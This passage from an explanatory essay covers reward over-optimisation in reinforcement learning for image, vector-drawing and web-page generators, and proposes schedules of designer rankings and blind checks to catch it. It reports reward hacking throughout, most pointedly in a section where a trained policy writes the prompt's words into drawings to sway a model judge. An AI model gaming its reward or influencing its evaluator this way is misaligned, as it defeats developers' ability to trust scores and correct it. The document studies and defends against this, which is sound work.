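Over-optimisation also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which train directly on comparisons. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses. Correcting for length bias didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

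Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat each response's quality as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the gain in true quality can't exceed

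$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that would suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ random draws improves very slowly as $M$ grows. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the bound and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

If $p$ is 0.01, increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the useful limit on the KL divergence from 5.3 to 7.6 and the largest possible gain by about 20%, from $3.3\sigma$ to $3.9\sigma$.

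Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$. A fit to $\log M$ was almost as good for that proxy, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. In DesignPref, designers' milder choices went against the majority about as often.

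This is useful guidance for collecting rankings, but the theory assumes that comparing two pages gives no information about a third, whereas reward models are meant to generalise. The experiments also only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy. Reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence for the same gain, so a developer can't apply these limits directly to a GRPO run.

### Reward hacking in image generators

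*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with and without a KL penalty, using three rewards. One used an object detector to check whether the image contained the right objects in the right places, another used text recognition to check whether a sign had the right words on it, and the third, PickScore, estimated human preference. The table compares each reward's own measure with DeQA and ImageReward, two automatic measures of image quality that were not used in training.

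| Reward | KL penalty | Reward's own measure | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects | No | 0.63 to 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects | Yes | 0.63 to 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Words on signs | No | 0.59 to 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Words on signs | Yes | 0.59 to 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 to 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 to 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

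The policy trained on the object detector's reward without a penalty reached 95% accuracy by making much uglier pictures. That reward was largely accurate, but it measured only part of what people want from an image. With a suitable penalty, the policy was just as accurate and image quality hardly changed, although training took longer.

With PickScore as the reward, variety fell, but none of these quality measures did, even without a penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest that the quality measures overlap with PickScore, so they can miss the same flaws.

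Liu and colleagues also conclude that a KL penalty isn't equivalent to stopping early, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it was. The results could both be correct, because the two papers made different comparisons. Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far from their starting point, and found the same true score with or without the penalty. Liu and colleagues compared policies with equal reward. A penalised policy reaches the same reward after moving less, and beyond the peak of Gao's curve, moving less means better quality. Plotting Flow-GRPO's image quality against distance would show whether the results are consistent. Gao and colleagues also warn that their finding may depend on their training settings.

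#### What each scorer misses

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro with several rewards, separately and together. Each reward mostly improved the kind of measure it resembled. Training on HPSv2 produced vivid, oversaturated images that followed the prompt less well. Training on rewards that checked for the objects named in the prompt produced plain scenes with lower aesthetic scores. Combining HPSv2 with an object detector gave steadier gains, but the images still looked unrealistic.

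Every version also produced malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each pair made for the same prompt, with visible defects in only one image. HPSv2 scored the image without defects higher in 53% of pairs, which is about chance, so training with it does almost nothing to discourage defects. A widely used aesthetic score rated that image higher in only 42% of pairs, a result unlikely to be due to chance. A policy trained on that score could therefore gain reward by adding defects.

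The number of training steps before images break down varies widely. In Wang and colleagues' Pref-GRPO experiments, image quality collapsed around step 160 of training on HPSv2, while the score kept rising. Hong and colleagues' HPSv2 run lasted about 1,200 steps before its measures began to collapse. The generators and training settings were different, so a developer can't rely on another project's step count as a safe limit.

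#### The same problem in drawings written as code

In *RULER*, Ran, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to write SVG illustrations and icons. One reward combined CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, with an aesthetic score and a human preference score. Researchers had developed all three mainly for photographs and similar images.

On icons, GRPO raised the aesthetic score from 4.4 to 6.2, far above any other version. But a separate score from the model GPT-5-mini, based on a list of quality criteria, fell from 0.395 to 0.262. The policy had learned to cover its icons with overlapping strokes and repeated decoration, and the average drawing grew from about 300 tokens to 6,300. On illustrations, the same reward raised the aesthetic score just as sharply, and GPT-5-mini's score rose slightly, from 0.432 to 0.464, although the pictures matched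 their prompts less well.

### Words written for the judge

The policy can also influence a model judge with text inside the picture. Ran and colleagues' usual reward had six criteria for each prompt, covering content, visual quality and style. When they used a stricter version that dropped style and concentrated on structure, the policy increasingly wrote the prompt's words into its drawings, for example as a decorative label naming the object it was supposed to draw.

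The researchers had expected something like this, and one of the six items penalised text hints, but the policy added them anyway. The final reward was a weighted average, so the other items could outweigh the penalty. If all six had equal weight, a label that raised the other five by more than 0.2 each would increase the reward even when the penalty item fell from 1 to 0. Giving zero reward to any drawing with a label would have removed this incentive, provided the judge detected the label.

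Web pages are harder to protect because they need text, so headlines can't be banned. A bakery's headline might describe the page as elegant and easy to use, which could influence a judge that reads the screenshot. No experiment here measured this on web pages, but the drawings show that a policy can learn to influence the judge with text without being instructed to deceive it. If the policy produces a label by chance and the score goes up, GRPO will reinforce it.

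### Loss of variety

A policy can also become repetitive when the reward model makes no mistakes at all. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain why by dividing a generator's outputs into kinds, such as different compositions or styles. If $w_k$ is the share of outputs of kind $k$ and $\bar r_k$ is their average reward, then in a simplified model of training

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\left(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\right).$$

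Kinds of page that score above the overall average become more common and the rest become rarer, until only the highest-scoring kind remains. Suppose half the bakery pages open with a photograph and average 0.6, and half open with an illustration and average 0.5. The odds in favour of photographs grow as $e^{0.1t}$, so pages with photographs make up 73% of the total at $t = 10$, 95% at $t = 30$ and over 99% at $t = 50$. A small difference in average reward is enough to eliminate the illustrated pages, even if they are excellent and many customers prefer them.

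Even if designers ranked every group themselves, the policy would narrow in the same way if they slightly preferred photographs on average. Each page's advantage depends on its own rank in the group, with no bonus for being unusual.

A KL penalty can stop the process before nearly all pages are of one kind. With the penalty, each page's probability under the best possible policy is its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the bakery example, a $\beta$ of 0.1 leaves 73% of pages with photographs and 27% with illustrations, however long training lasts. A $\beta$ of 0.02 leaves fewer than 1% with illustrations.

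#### The evidence in images and designs

Flow-GRPO's PickScore run shows this failure most clearly. Without the KL penalty, the images converged on one style, and different random starting points gave nearly identical pictures. Every reported measure of single-image quality had improved, so the loss of variety could not be seen in those averages. With the penalty, the images stayed varied, and PickScore was only 0.1 points lower.

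*DiverseGRPO* reports that images generated late in training had similar faces and camera angles. Its method gives extra reward to uncommon kinds of image and changes the penalty on drift. This produced 13% to 18% more variety at matched quality scores, so at least some of the lost variety was not necessary for better images.

The ordinary KL penalty is poorly suited to protecting variety in these generators. The first third of the denoising steps, when the image's composition is not yet settled, accounted for about two thirds of the change in variety. But the penalty is weakest at the start because it divides by the amount of noise, which is greatest there. A policy that writes code has no denoising steps, so the finding doesn't apply to it directly.

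There is less evidence for design models. The watercolour paintings in Hugging Face's reproduction became more alike, but using a single prompt and a narrow pool of references contributed to that. A test on web pages would need several pages for each of many prompts, and a comparison of how much the pages for the same prompt differ before and after training.

#### Why later rankings teach less

Narrow outputs also weaken the training signal. Suppose the true quality of the pages in a group has a standard deviation of 1 and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The scorer will put about 85% of pairs in the right order. If the pages become more similar and the standard deviation of their true quality falls to 0.25, the same scorer will order only about 65% of pairs correctly. Because GRPO standardises the scores, the policy's steps don't shrink as the scores become less reliable.

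Designers also find it hard to rank four nearly identical pages, and will disagree more about them. If every page opens with a photograph, a new reward model trained on the designers' rankings would learn small distinctions among photographs and nothing about illustrations.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, provide some evidence that varied groups help. They trained a model to reproduce pictures as SVG code, with a reward based on similarity to the original. Raising the sampling temperature to as much as 1.2 gave more varied attempts and better results, but higher temperatures made training unstable. Increasing the number of attempts per picture from 8 to 64 also gave more variety and better results. Because their reward compared each attempt with a known target, this shows that variety helps when the scorer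 is reliable. With a taste model, greater variety could also expose the policy to more of the model's errors.

### What the closed loop adds

Because the same reward model scores every batch in a closed loop, even a slight bias can outgrow much larger random errors. A run of 200 steps with 128 groups per step has 25,600 groups. If each group contributes a random error with a standard deviation of 1, these errors typically add up to about 160. If each group also contributes an error of 0.1 in favour of large photographs, the total bias is 2,560, or 16 times the total random error.

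The bias can also grow as the policy moves away from the pages designers ranked. New rankings of the pages it now generates can interrupt this, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the gains shrink with each round of retraining.

A designer who ranked the groups would soon notice that the order button had disappeared, or that every page used the same photograph. In a closed loop, the developer mainly watches the reward, which rises whether the pages are improving, getting worse or becoming identical. The proxy score doesn't show the peak in Gao's curves. Gao and colleagues found it only because they also had the gold score. A design project has no such score unless people compare pages from different stages of the run.

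More automatic measures help only if they miss different failures. Flow-GRPO's separate quality scores detected the ugly pictures produced by training on the object reward but missed the loss of variety under PickScore. In Ran and colleagues' work, GPT-5-mini detected the overdecorated icons because its criteria differed from the reward's. If the developers had used the aesthetic score for both training and testing, the worst icons would have scored best.

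### Runs that improved human ratings

In Gao's curves, the true score rises before it falls, so a short run should improve it, and a strong KL penalty should keep the policy on the rising part. InstructGPT was trained with a KL penalty and did well with human raters, which is consistent with this account. These experiments therefore don't show that optimising a learned reward usually makes designs worse.

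For visual designs, the human evidence is more scattered. ReLook's policy trained for only 40 steps, and five annotators clearly preferred its pages to the untrained model's. But none of the experiments on images or designs asked people to compare the results of a short run with a strong KL penalty. Flow-GRPO would have been a good candidate for such a test, and it shows that the penalty preserves quality and variety according to automatic measures and sample images.

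The clearest result from human evaluation comes from a run with no KL penalty, in which Ran and colleagues trained their main model, RULER, on the six criteria that included style. In a blind comparison on 150 prompts, people preferred RULER's drawings 122 times and those of the original Qwen3-8B 14 times, with 14 ties. RULER also beat the four-times-larger Qwen3-32B by 84 to 43. Its narrow lead over VectorFusion, a slower method that optimises each drawing separately, could be due to chance.

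The badly overdecorated icons came from the same starting model and training method but a different reward, so the choice of reward can matter more than the KL penalty. In a separate check on 900 drawings, RULER's kind of scoring had a rank correlation of 0.79 with human ratings, against 0.61 for the aesthetic score and 0.55 for CLIP. The starting model was also weak at drawing, which left plenty of room for improvement before over-optimisation set in. Training used a low learning rate, which would have limited how far the policy moved, so a longer run might still have over-optimised the reward.

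Rodriguez and colleagues also got better results without a KL penalty, which had made their reward level off early. Their policy had a specific picture to reproduce, so a higher reward generally meant a closer copy. A bakery page has no such target, so if the reward keeps rising without the penalty, the pages could be improving or the reward model's errors could be growing.

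## Ways to keep a closed loop tied to human judgement

The reward in a closed loop can rise while the pages get worse, so the developer needs people to judge the policy's current pages. Designers can rank samples at intervals while the reward model scores everything in between.

### A schedule with designers in it

One workable schedule, with example numbers for a run of 200 GRPO steps, goes like this:

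1. Designers rank 1,000 groups of four pages from the SFT policy, and the developer fits a reward model to the rankings.
2. The policy trains against that reward model for 50 steps, or fewer if a warning sign appears.
3. The current policy writes 200 new groups of four, for prompts it hasn't trained on.
4. Designers rank these groups without seeing the reward model's scores.
5. The developer measures how often the reward model puts the new pairs in the designers' order.
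6. The developer refits the reward model to all the rankings collected so far, holding some of the new ones back for testing.
7. Designers compare the new policy's pages blind with an earlier version's, and the developer either returns to step 2 or stops.

If $D_t$ is the set of rankings after round $t$, the loop is

$$D_t = D_{t-1} \cup \{\text{rankings of pages from } \pi_t\}, \qquad r_{t+1} = \text{fit}(D_t), \qquad \pi_{t+1} = \text{train}(r_{t+1}, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

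Developers of text models have used loops like this for years. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the same three operations, and *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives pseudocode for a version that uses GRPO on conversations. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams usually make more than one pass.

Projects differ in what they use as the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyses a version that keeps the original policy as the reference for every update, so the KL penalty covers the total drift since the start. If a project updates the reference each round, the penalty covers only recent drift and small shifts can add up, so the SFT model is the safer reference for a design project.

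### Evidence for ranking in rounds

Anthropic ran the cleanest test, on text. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained two chat assistants with identical settings, each on about 44,000 comparisons. The first assistant's comparisons all came from a base dataset, collected mostly with models that had not been through reinforcement learning. The second's came in equal parts from that dataset, from best-of-N selection and from models already in reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. Because the datasets were the same size, the gain came from what people had compared, not from extra labour.

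Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches for *Llama 2* (2023) and trained five successive versions of its chat model. It did not train a matching model without rounds, so the project shows that the schedule works at scale but not how much it adds. The third version trained only on outputs from the second and became worse at writing rhyming lines. Adding the best outputs from all earlier rounds fixed this. A design generator could similarly become worse at dashboards if a project spent a round on landing pages and discarded the older data.

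*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of another Meta product, a model that plays characters in social chat. The researchers refitted the reward model as each batch of comparisons arrived, and tested it on batches collected before and after each refit. Annotators made some comparisons by judging replies in saved conversations, and others while chatting with the character live.

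| Batch | Saved, before refit | Saved, after refit | Live, before refit | Live, after refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

Before each refit, the reward model was not much better than chance on the newest saved conversations and close to chance on the live ones. A developer who had checked only the old test set would have seen an accuracy of about 72%. The paper doesn't say whether the test comparisons were kept out of the refit, so some of the improvement after the refit could be memorisation. That doubt doesn't affect the accuracies measured before each refit, which are the worrying ones.

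A reward model's accuracy can fall because the model is out of date or because the comparisons have become harder. Bai and colleagues' final reward model had trained on data from every stage, yet its accuracy was 74% on outputs from the early models, 70% on those from best-of-N selection and 67% on those from reinforcement learning. In *Llama 2*, one reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs that annotators called significantly different and 54.7% of those they found nearly equal. Testing the old and refitted reward models on the same new pairs, held out of the refit, separates the two causes. If the refitted model does much better, the old one was out of date. If both do badly, the policy's pages have probably become too alike to rank reliably.

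The closest evidence for interfaces comes from *GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Figma plugin that learns from designers without changing the generator's weights. A designer picks one of eight generated screens and edits it, and the plugin then updates the generator's instructions, its reference screens and a scoring model. After several rounds with 12 practitioners, the scoring model ranked the chosen screen above an unchosen one 64.7% of the time. On a fixed set of screens, which removes differences in difficulty between rounds, the figure was 59.6%. The improvement came from using the designers' choices between candidates. Just adding each finished screen to the references eventually did worse than keeping the original references.

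### Limiting each round

A KL penalty applies throughout training but may be weak. For its larger models, *Llama 2* set $\beta$ to 0.005 and rescaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1. A policy with a KL divergence of 20 from its reference would then lose only 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation of reward. *Llama 2* also limited training to between 200 and 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

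On those prompts, the developer can compare the scores of two reward models, because the training reward alone keeps rising past the peak. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained the policy against one and used the other only for checking. The two scores agreed early in training and then separated, with the checking model giving the lower score. A developer can end the block of steps when that gap opens. This method leaves only half the data for the training scorer, and Bai and colleagues warn that the two models may share the same mistakes, in which case no gap appears.

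Nie and colleagues limit how often a reward model scores a new version's reply above the old version's. They keep this learned win rate below 65% and aim for 60%. They set the limit after a failure with their twelfth version, whose win rate was 70.7% under the reward model for user conversations but 43.7% under another for conversations with internal testers. In a seven-day test with real users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The next three versions improved engagement again.

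This is a useful alarm, and it takes only minutes to compute for web pages. The specific limit is less transferable, because it rests on eight versions, all text and only one of them bad. The measure of success was how much people used the product, which flattery can increase too. An interface scorer that is right 60% of the time may need a lower limit.

### Checks that a page must pass

Some faults can be detected without a reward model. A program can test whether a page renders, and the developer can give any page that fails a lower reward than any working page. Zero may not be low enough, because Bradley-Terry scores can be negative. In the bakery group, page C scored -1.7, so a broken page with a reward of zero would have beaten it. In the ReLook experiment, a rule of this kind added about one point out of 100, and few other measures require so few resources. The rule doesn't measure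 taste, though, and the developer has to exclude pages that failed because the renderer timed out, as the watercolour project did.

Text aimed at the judge is harder to catch. If the judge sees only the screenshot, comments in the code can't influence it, but visible words still can. A developer could replace a headline such as "an elegant, easy-to-use bakery site" with neutral words, render the page again and compare the two scores. A large drop would suggest that the judge was rewarding the praise. The check would double the rendering and scoring for each page checked, and it would sometimes flag honest copy, such as "elegant wedding cakes". This check is only a proposal, and the labelled drawings described earlier show only why it might be needed.

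Hiding a feature from the reward model isn't enough to control it. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text given to their reward model, yet over 120 training steps the policy's average rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply. They attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. So they also count such features directly in the policy's outputs and in the preferred and rejected replies. For web pages, the equivalent would be a running record of the photograph's size, the order button's position and the amount of text. If the average photograph doubles in size in 50 steps, someone should look at the pages, regardless of the reward.

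### Several reward models

A developer can fit several reward models to the rankings and lower a page's reward when they disagree about it. With $\tilde r_j$ as the score from model $j$, the reward becomes

$$r(x,y) = \text{mean}_j\, \tilde r_j(x,y) - \lambda\, \text{std}_j\, \tilde r_j(x,y).$$

The tilde means that each model's average for the group has been subtracted. Without this step, the formula would penalize harmless differences, since each model adds its own arbitrary constant to the score of every page for a prompt.

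Suppose three models give page B scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and give a page with a full-screen photograph 0.1, 1.6 and 3.1. The photograph page has the higher average, 1.6 to 1.0. With $\lambda = 1$, its reward falls to 0.1, while page B's falls only to 0.9.

The method depends on the models giving different scores where they are wrong. If every designer ranking favours larger photographs and none includes a full-screen one, all three models may extrapolate in the same direction and give a full-screen photograph a high score. Fitting the models from different starting networks should help more than changing only the random seed, but it can't replace having designers rank the page itself.

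None of the design projects described so far used this penalty. The closest tests, such as the one by Bai and colleagues, used extra scorers to check text models. Nie and colleagues trained against a model that scores one reply at a time and, when evaluating the result, added a model that compares two replies. Both projects show that a second scorer can give a warning, but not that subtracting the disagreement from the reward produces better outputs.

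### Choosing what designers rank

Disagreement between reward models can also help decide which pairs designers should compare. One method tested in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has several reward models predict the preference for every possible pair in a batch, then sends people the pairs with the most varied predictions. Those pairs are records of an agent's behaviour, not designs.

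If three models put the chance that B beats D at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is 0.107, and a designer's answer will show which model is closer. If all three give 0.5, the average is the same but the variance is zero. The models agree that B and D are evenly matched, so they would probably learn less from the designer's answer.

Peng and colleagues chose questions for each new user by expected information gain. For each candidate pair, their method calculates how much each possible answer would narrow down which earlier raters the user resembles, then averages over the answers. It asks about the pair with the highest average. Eight such questions gave an improvement of about one percentage point, but this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the questions well rather than from asking any at all.

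Choosing the training prompts with the lowest average reward can skew the selection. When Nie and colleagues did this, they ended up with four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because their reward model gave long conversations lower scores whatever their quality. They switched to the prompts on which the scores of several replies varied most. A design project would have the same problem, since rankings never compare pages across prompts.

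Any such selection biases the accuracy measurement in step 5 of the schedule. Pairs chosen because they are hard for the reward model to rank will make it look less accurate than it is on typical pages. A simple solution is to choose 100 of the 200 groups at random, measure accuracy only on those, and select the other 100 for their value as training data.

More than one designer should also judge each random group. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each of a set of text pairs. When they tested their reward model against one annotator's answers, training seemed to have no effect, with accuracy at 59.0% before and between 58.9% and 60.2% after. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. For training, however, one answer per pair worked as well as unanimous answers. A developer can therefore have one designer judge each training group and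 three judge each test group.

### Keeping the pages varied

Rankings teach little once all four pages in a group look the same. The direct remedy is to add a bonus to the reward for a page's distance from the rest of its group:

$$r_i = q_i + \lambda\, d_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the quality score and $d_i$ the average distance to the other pages. DiverseGRPO gained variety in images at matched quality scores with a related bonus. For web pages the difficulty is in $d_i$. If it measures differences between screenshots, a page with an odd background colour earns as much as one with a new layout, so the bonus is open to reward hacking itself. Multiplying distance by quality, as the text experiment on group rewards did, at least denies the bonus to bad pages. In small groups, GRPO also cancels most of it unless the developer corrects for that.

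Other measures change only what people see. Bai and colleagues worried that reinforcement learning would narrow the data they collected, so they had crowdworkers talk to several snapshots of the policy from different points in training. *Llama 2* reports that the best sampling temperature changed with training, and reached 1.2 to 1.3 for the reinforcement-learned model when sampling 10 to 100 outputs. Using several snapshots and adjusting the temperature are both easy to copy, and they give the reward model a wider range of pages to learn from, but the policy can still converge on one design if the reward favours it.

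### The blind check

The measures above all use or adjust the reward model, whereas in a blind check people judge directly whether training has improved the pages. Designers see two unlabelled pages for the same new prompt, one from the trained policy and one from the SFT model, in random order, and choose the better one. Each prompt should appear once, and each page should be the model's first attempt, not one selected from several.

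The SFT model is the right opponent for two reasons. First, reinforcement learning is expensive, and if the resulting model doesn't beat the SFT model it started from, the developer should ship the SFT model, as Cumulus did. Second, the SFT model stays the same from round to round, so small gains can add up visibly. In Nie and colleagues' early versions, people preferred each new model to the one before it only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 53.6% to 57.6% according to the reward model's scores. Against a fixed opponent, GPT-4o, the win rate rose from 37.4% to 46.2% over four versions.

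With $n$ comparisons and a true win rate $p$, the measured rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is at most $0.5/\sqrt n$. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or at most about $98/\sqrt n$ percentage points. The times below assume 20 seconds per comparison, since Peng and colleagues' raters took 15 to 24 seconds.

| Comparisons | 95% margin | Lowest win rate clearly above 50% | Time |
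|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 59.8% | 33 minutes |
| 200 | 6.9 points | 56.9% | 1.1 hours |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 54.9% | 2.2 hours |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 53.1% | 5.6 hours |
| 2,500 | 2.0 points | 52.0% | 13.9 hours |

Winning 60 of 100 comparisons is barely enough to show that the policy is better than the SFT model. If the true win rate is 60%, a check of 100 comparisons will reach 60 wins only about half the time. Detecting a true win rate of 60% with 80% probability takes about 200 comparisons, and detecting one of 55% takes about 780.

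Lee and colleagues, for example, had their 12 practitioners compare screens from the adjusted system with screens from the system before any feedback. The practitioners preferred the adjusted system in 61.5% of 239 decisive comparisons. The margin of error is 6.3 points, which gives a plausible range of roughly 55% to 68%. But each person made about 20 comparisons, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other, so the real margin is wider. Counting people instead of comparisons is more cautious. Eight favoured the adjusted system, one favoured the original and three were tied. If feedback made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

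These practitioners judged systems adjusted to their own taste, which was the tool's purpose. If the policy has to serve other people, some of the judges should be designers whose rankings were not used to train the reward model.

### When to stop

Suppose a developer runs 100 blind comparisons against the SFT model after each of four blocks of training, and the policy wins 56%, 61%, 60% and 57% of them. These results are too close to show which checkpoint is best. They differ by at most 5 points, while the margin of error for the difference between two of them is about 14 points, $\sqrt 2$ times the margin for a single result. The policy may have improved throughout, even though the win rates rise and fall as they would in an over-optimised run that peaked after the second block.

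Comparing the two checkpoints directly is a better use of the same time. With 200 comparisons each against the SFT model, the margin on the difference is 9.8 points. With 400 comparisons between the checkpoints themselves, it is 4.9, and the gap to detect is about as large. This suggests using different opponents for different decisions:

- During a block, stop early if a second reward model's score separates from the first, or if the learned win rate passes the limit.
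- After a block, compare the new checkpoint with the previous one. If the new one clearly loses, go back to the previous checkpoint, refit the reward model and train for fewer steps. If the result is unclear, continue, because a typical round's gain is too small for 400 comparisons to confirm.
- End the run when two blocks in a row bring no visible gain, or when even the refitted reward model is near chance on the policy's new pages.
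- Before release, test the chosen checkpoint against the SFT model with about 800 comparisons on unused prompts.

The last test needs new comparisons because the developer picked the winner from several noisy results, and the highest is probably an overestimate. Repeated checks also raise the risk of a false alarm. If each check has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a checkpoint worse, five independent checks have a 12% chance of at least one such mistake.

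### The designers' hours

If each ranking takes one minute, ranking the 1,000 groups at the start takes 16.7 hours, and ranking 200 groups in each of the four rounds takes another 13.3 hours in total. Four checks of 400 comparisons each add 8.9 hours and the final test adds 4.4, bringing the total to about 43 hours. Having two more designers judge the random groups in each round would raise it to about 57 hours. Ranking every group in a run of this length would take about 427 hours, so the schedule needs about 10% of that time, or about 13% with the extra designers.

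The developer can save time by doing some of the checking during ranking. For *Llama 2*, Meta sampled from both the old and the new model in the next round of labelling, which let it compare the two without extra labelling. A group of four bakery pages could include one from the previous checkpoint. Ranking the group would then give three comparisons between old and new, though these provide less evidence than three independent comparisons because they all involve the same old page.

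The time it takes for rankings to arrive may matter more than the hours of work they require. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes buying comparisons of text from an outside supplier. The data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks, a small contract costs around $500,000, and buyers often have to throw out much of the early data while they settle the instructions. At that pace, each round of the schedule would wait a week for its rankings, whereas five designers working in-house could rank 200 groups in 40 minutes.
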